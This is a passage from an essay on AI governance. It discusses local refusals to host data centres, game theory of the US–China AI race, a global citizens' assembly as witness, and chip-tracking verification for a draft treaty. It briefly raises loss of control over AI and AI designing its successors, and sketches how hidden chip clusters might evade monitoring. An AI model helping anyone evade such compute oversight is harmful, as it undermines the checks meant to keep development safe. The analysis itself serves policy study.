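A local refusal is also more likely to move a data centre than to stop it. The United States has nearly 20,000 incorporated towns and cities, so 40 refusals rule out about 0.2% of them. Far fewer places have enough electricity and land, but developers can also look abroad. Sweden's nuclear waste company looked elsewhere after Storuman refused. An AI company that can spread its computers over several sites needs only a few places to agree.

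Refusals to host data centres could still slow AI development if they spread. A company that planned to open a large data centre in 2028 and had to start again elsewhere might lose a year or two. If whole states refused, companies would have fewer places to build, and the places still willing could demand more in return. But some of those places might be poorer towns, or countries where residents have no vote. Local votes would then have changed who lives beside the data centres without giving anyone a say over the models that run in them.

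### The race as a stag hunt

Voters who could stop AI development in their own country might still hesitate if they expected a rival country to continue. In September 2026 Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, described this as one race inside another. AI companies compete with each other, while the American and Chinese governments each fear that slowing down would give the other an advantage. American companies and officials cite the rivalry with China as their main argument against binding rules at home. That argument would lose its force if the two governments could agree to slow down.

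Landemore and Tang think such a race is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people see it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. In a stag hunt, named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, a party of hunters can catch a stag if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather share the stag, but one who expects someone else to leave will go after the hare. For AI, the stag is development slow enough to be made safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

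Which game describes the race depends on what a lead is worth. Suppose that each side can pace, meaning slow down, or race, and that one side values the possible results like this:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This side paces | 4 | 0 |
| This side races | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival paces. Pacing is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, so pacing is better if *p* is above two-thirds. A government that is 80% sure its rival will pace should pace too, and one that is 50% sure should race, even though both would like everyone to pace.

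If racing alone is instead worth 5, perhaps because the leader could dominate its rival for good, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for every possible value of *p*. Even a government that was certain its rival had stopped would keep racing, so trust alone would not stop the race.

Cooperation in a stag hunt also gets harder with more hunters. Suppose each of the six companies that signed the White House accord needs the other five to pace, and gives each an independent 90% chance of doing so. The chance that all five will pace is then 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which is below the two-thirds the company needs. Leicht warns that if even one major developer abandoned the agreement, almost as much risk would remain.

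### Evidence about which game it is

Public statements by companies and governments don't show whether the AI race is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Within hours of Amodei's September essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with it and made the same pledge on evaluators, and Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right". Developers in a stag hunt would say this, but so would developers in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone wants the others to slow down. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering", and an American official told reporters that the United States had to win the race. But even in a stag hunt, a government that distrusted its rival would want to race.

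How a company or government responds to good evidence that its rivals have slowed down would be more informative. If it slows down too, the race is probably a stag hunt. If it speeds up, it must value a lead more than shared safety. Attitudes to inspection could also help, because a government that wants a shared slowdown should welcome inspectors on both sides, while one that plans to cheat will want them only in the other country. Amodei reports that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. That suggests some shared fear of accidents, although neither government gives up much by setting one up.

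The value of a lead in AI is partly a question of fact. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long. He doubts that a slightly better model would bring military domination, since factories, energy and alliances also matter. The 2025 draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A six-month lead would matter little if AI kept improving steadily, but it could matter a great deal if AI systems were designing their own successors and the leader's advantage kept growing. Researchers could therefore track whether the gap between leaders and followers grows as AI takes over more of the research.

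Beliefs about danger matter as much as the size of the lead. Suppose racing alone is worth 5 if the winner keeps control of its AI and nothing if it doesn't. If the chance of losing control is *q*, racing alone is worth 5(1 − *q*) on average, which is less than 4 once *q* is above 20%. Given the same facts, a leader who agrees with Yann LeCun would see a prisoner's dilemma, while one who agrees with Geoffrey Hinton would see a stag hunt. Singer expects that China's position may change as its companies see more signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. If he is right, sharing evidence of accidents with a rival could do more to bring about a slowdown than keeping it secret, at least when the evidence doesn't also help the rival build better models.

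### A global assembly as the witness

Landemore and Tang argue that a stag hunt needs assurance rather than force. Each side must be able to check that the others are pacing, and all sides must trust whoever does the checking. Evaluators inside the companies could provide some evidence, but a Chinese official has little reason to trust evaluators an American company invited in, especially if they apply safety limits the company set for itself. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents the whole world and is independent of both companies and national governments.

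An assembly would have advantages in this role. Its members wouldn't own shares in AI companies or hope for a job in one, and most would come from countries that can't win the AI race. If the assembly announced that an American company had broken an agreed limit, the White House would find it harder to dismiss the finding as Chinese propaganda.

But randomly selected people can't tell whether a distant data centre is training a forbidden model. They would have to rely on inspectors, so the governments would need to trust the inspectors first. Some of the evidence would be secret, and neither government would want to show it to several hundred strangers. The Chinese government might also forbid its citizens to take part.

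Governments have usually preferred to check compliance themselves. Under the 1987 treaty that banned their medium-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union stationed inspectors outside each other's factories. Neither needed a neutral witness, because each trusted its own inspectors. A world assembly would probably be better at deciding what the limits should be and whether to lift them than at checking compliance, since those decisions are questions of value. It could also publish its own judgement when two sets of inspectors disagreed, which might matter to the many countries without their own inspectors.

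### How a treaty could check compliance

World leaders at least have a place to discuss a treaty. The UN Security Council held a session on AI on 23 September 2026, where Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Hendrix, 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*). The United States and China each have a veto, so the council can't impose a limit that either rejects.

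Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks the two countries could agree on limits without trusting each other. She proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, and on which work would slow or stop when the signs appeared, rather than negotiate a permanent speed limit. She accepts that nobody could detect all cheating, but wants to make it risky and expensive enough that keeping the agreement is the better choice.

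Detection can help even if racing alone is worth 5. Suppose that the rival discovers a cheat with probability *d*, early enough to catch up, so that both sides end up racing and get 2. Cheating on a rival that paces is then worth 5 − 3*d* on average, which is less than 4 if *d* is above one-third. Inspection also protects an honest side, which gets 2*d* instead of 0 when its rival cheats. With both effects, pacing is better whenever *p* is greater than 2(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 + *d*):

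| Chance of catching a cheat in time | How sure each side must be that the other will pace |
|---|---|
| 25% | Pacing never pays |
| 50% | More than 67% |
| 67% | More than 40% |
| 90% | More than 11% |

With good enough inspection, two governments that barely trust each other could both slow down. This assumes that a side that discovers cheating can catch up completely. If AI were improving itself quickly, discovering the cheating a month late might be no better than never discovering it.

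The draft treaty relies mainly on tracking chips to detect cheating. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies make. The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations in total, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban is strict enough that it would have covered the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times as many calculations as the limit.

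Verification would work roughly like this:

1. Member countries find the existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence work, electricity use and whistleblowers.
2. They follow new chips from the factory, so that nobody can smuggle them out of the system.
3. Owners move any large group of chips into monitored buildings. The limit outside them is the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.
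4. Inspectors check whether the chips in these buildings are running existing models, which the treaty allows, or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later replace some of the inspections.

The limit of 16 chips is sensible. If each performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second in practice, 16 of them would take about a week to reach the level that requires approval, but two years of continuous running to reach the banned level. Someone evading the limit could reach the banned level in a week by linking 100 hidden groups of 16, but sales records or electricity use might reveal the 1,600 chips, which would be worth about $50 million.

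Better training methods let developers get more from the same number of calculations, so a model trained just below the limit in five years could be far more capable than one trained just below it today. The draft would therefore also restrict some AI research, and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Research is much harder to track than chips, because inspectors can't easily find out what a mathematician has worked out at home. Singer adds that the science of verification is still young and that nobody yet knows how much is technically possible. The restrictions would also stop scientists from doing work that is now legal, which many people would regard as a serious loss of freedom.

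A treaty binds governments, so each country would still have to pass laws to bind its companies. Governments can also withdraw from treaties, as the United States did from the medium-range missile treaty in 2019. Members of the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons can leave with three months' notice. The draft treaty on superintelligence lists sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt dangerous projects. Those threats would be credible against a small country, but much less so against the United States or China.

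An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. This is realistic, because no limit can work without them. But it would leave most of the world's people depending on the judgement of two governments they did not elect. The treaty could give those people some control by letting the council tighten the limits on its own but relax them only after a worldwide vote.
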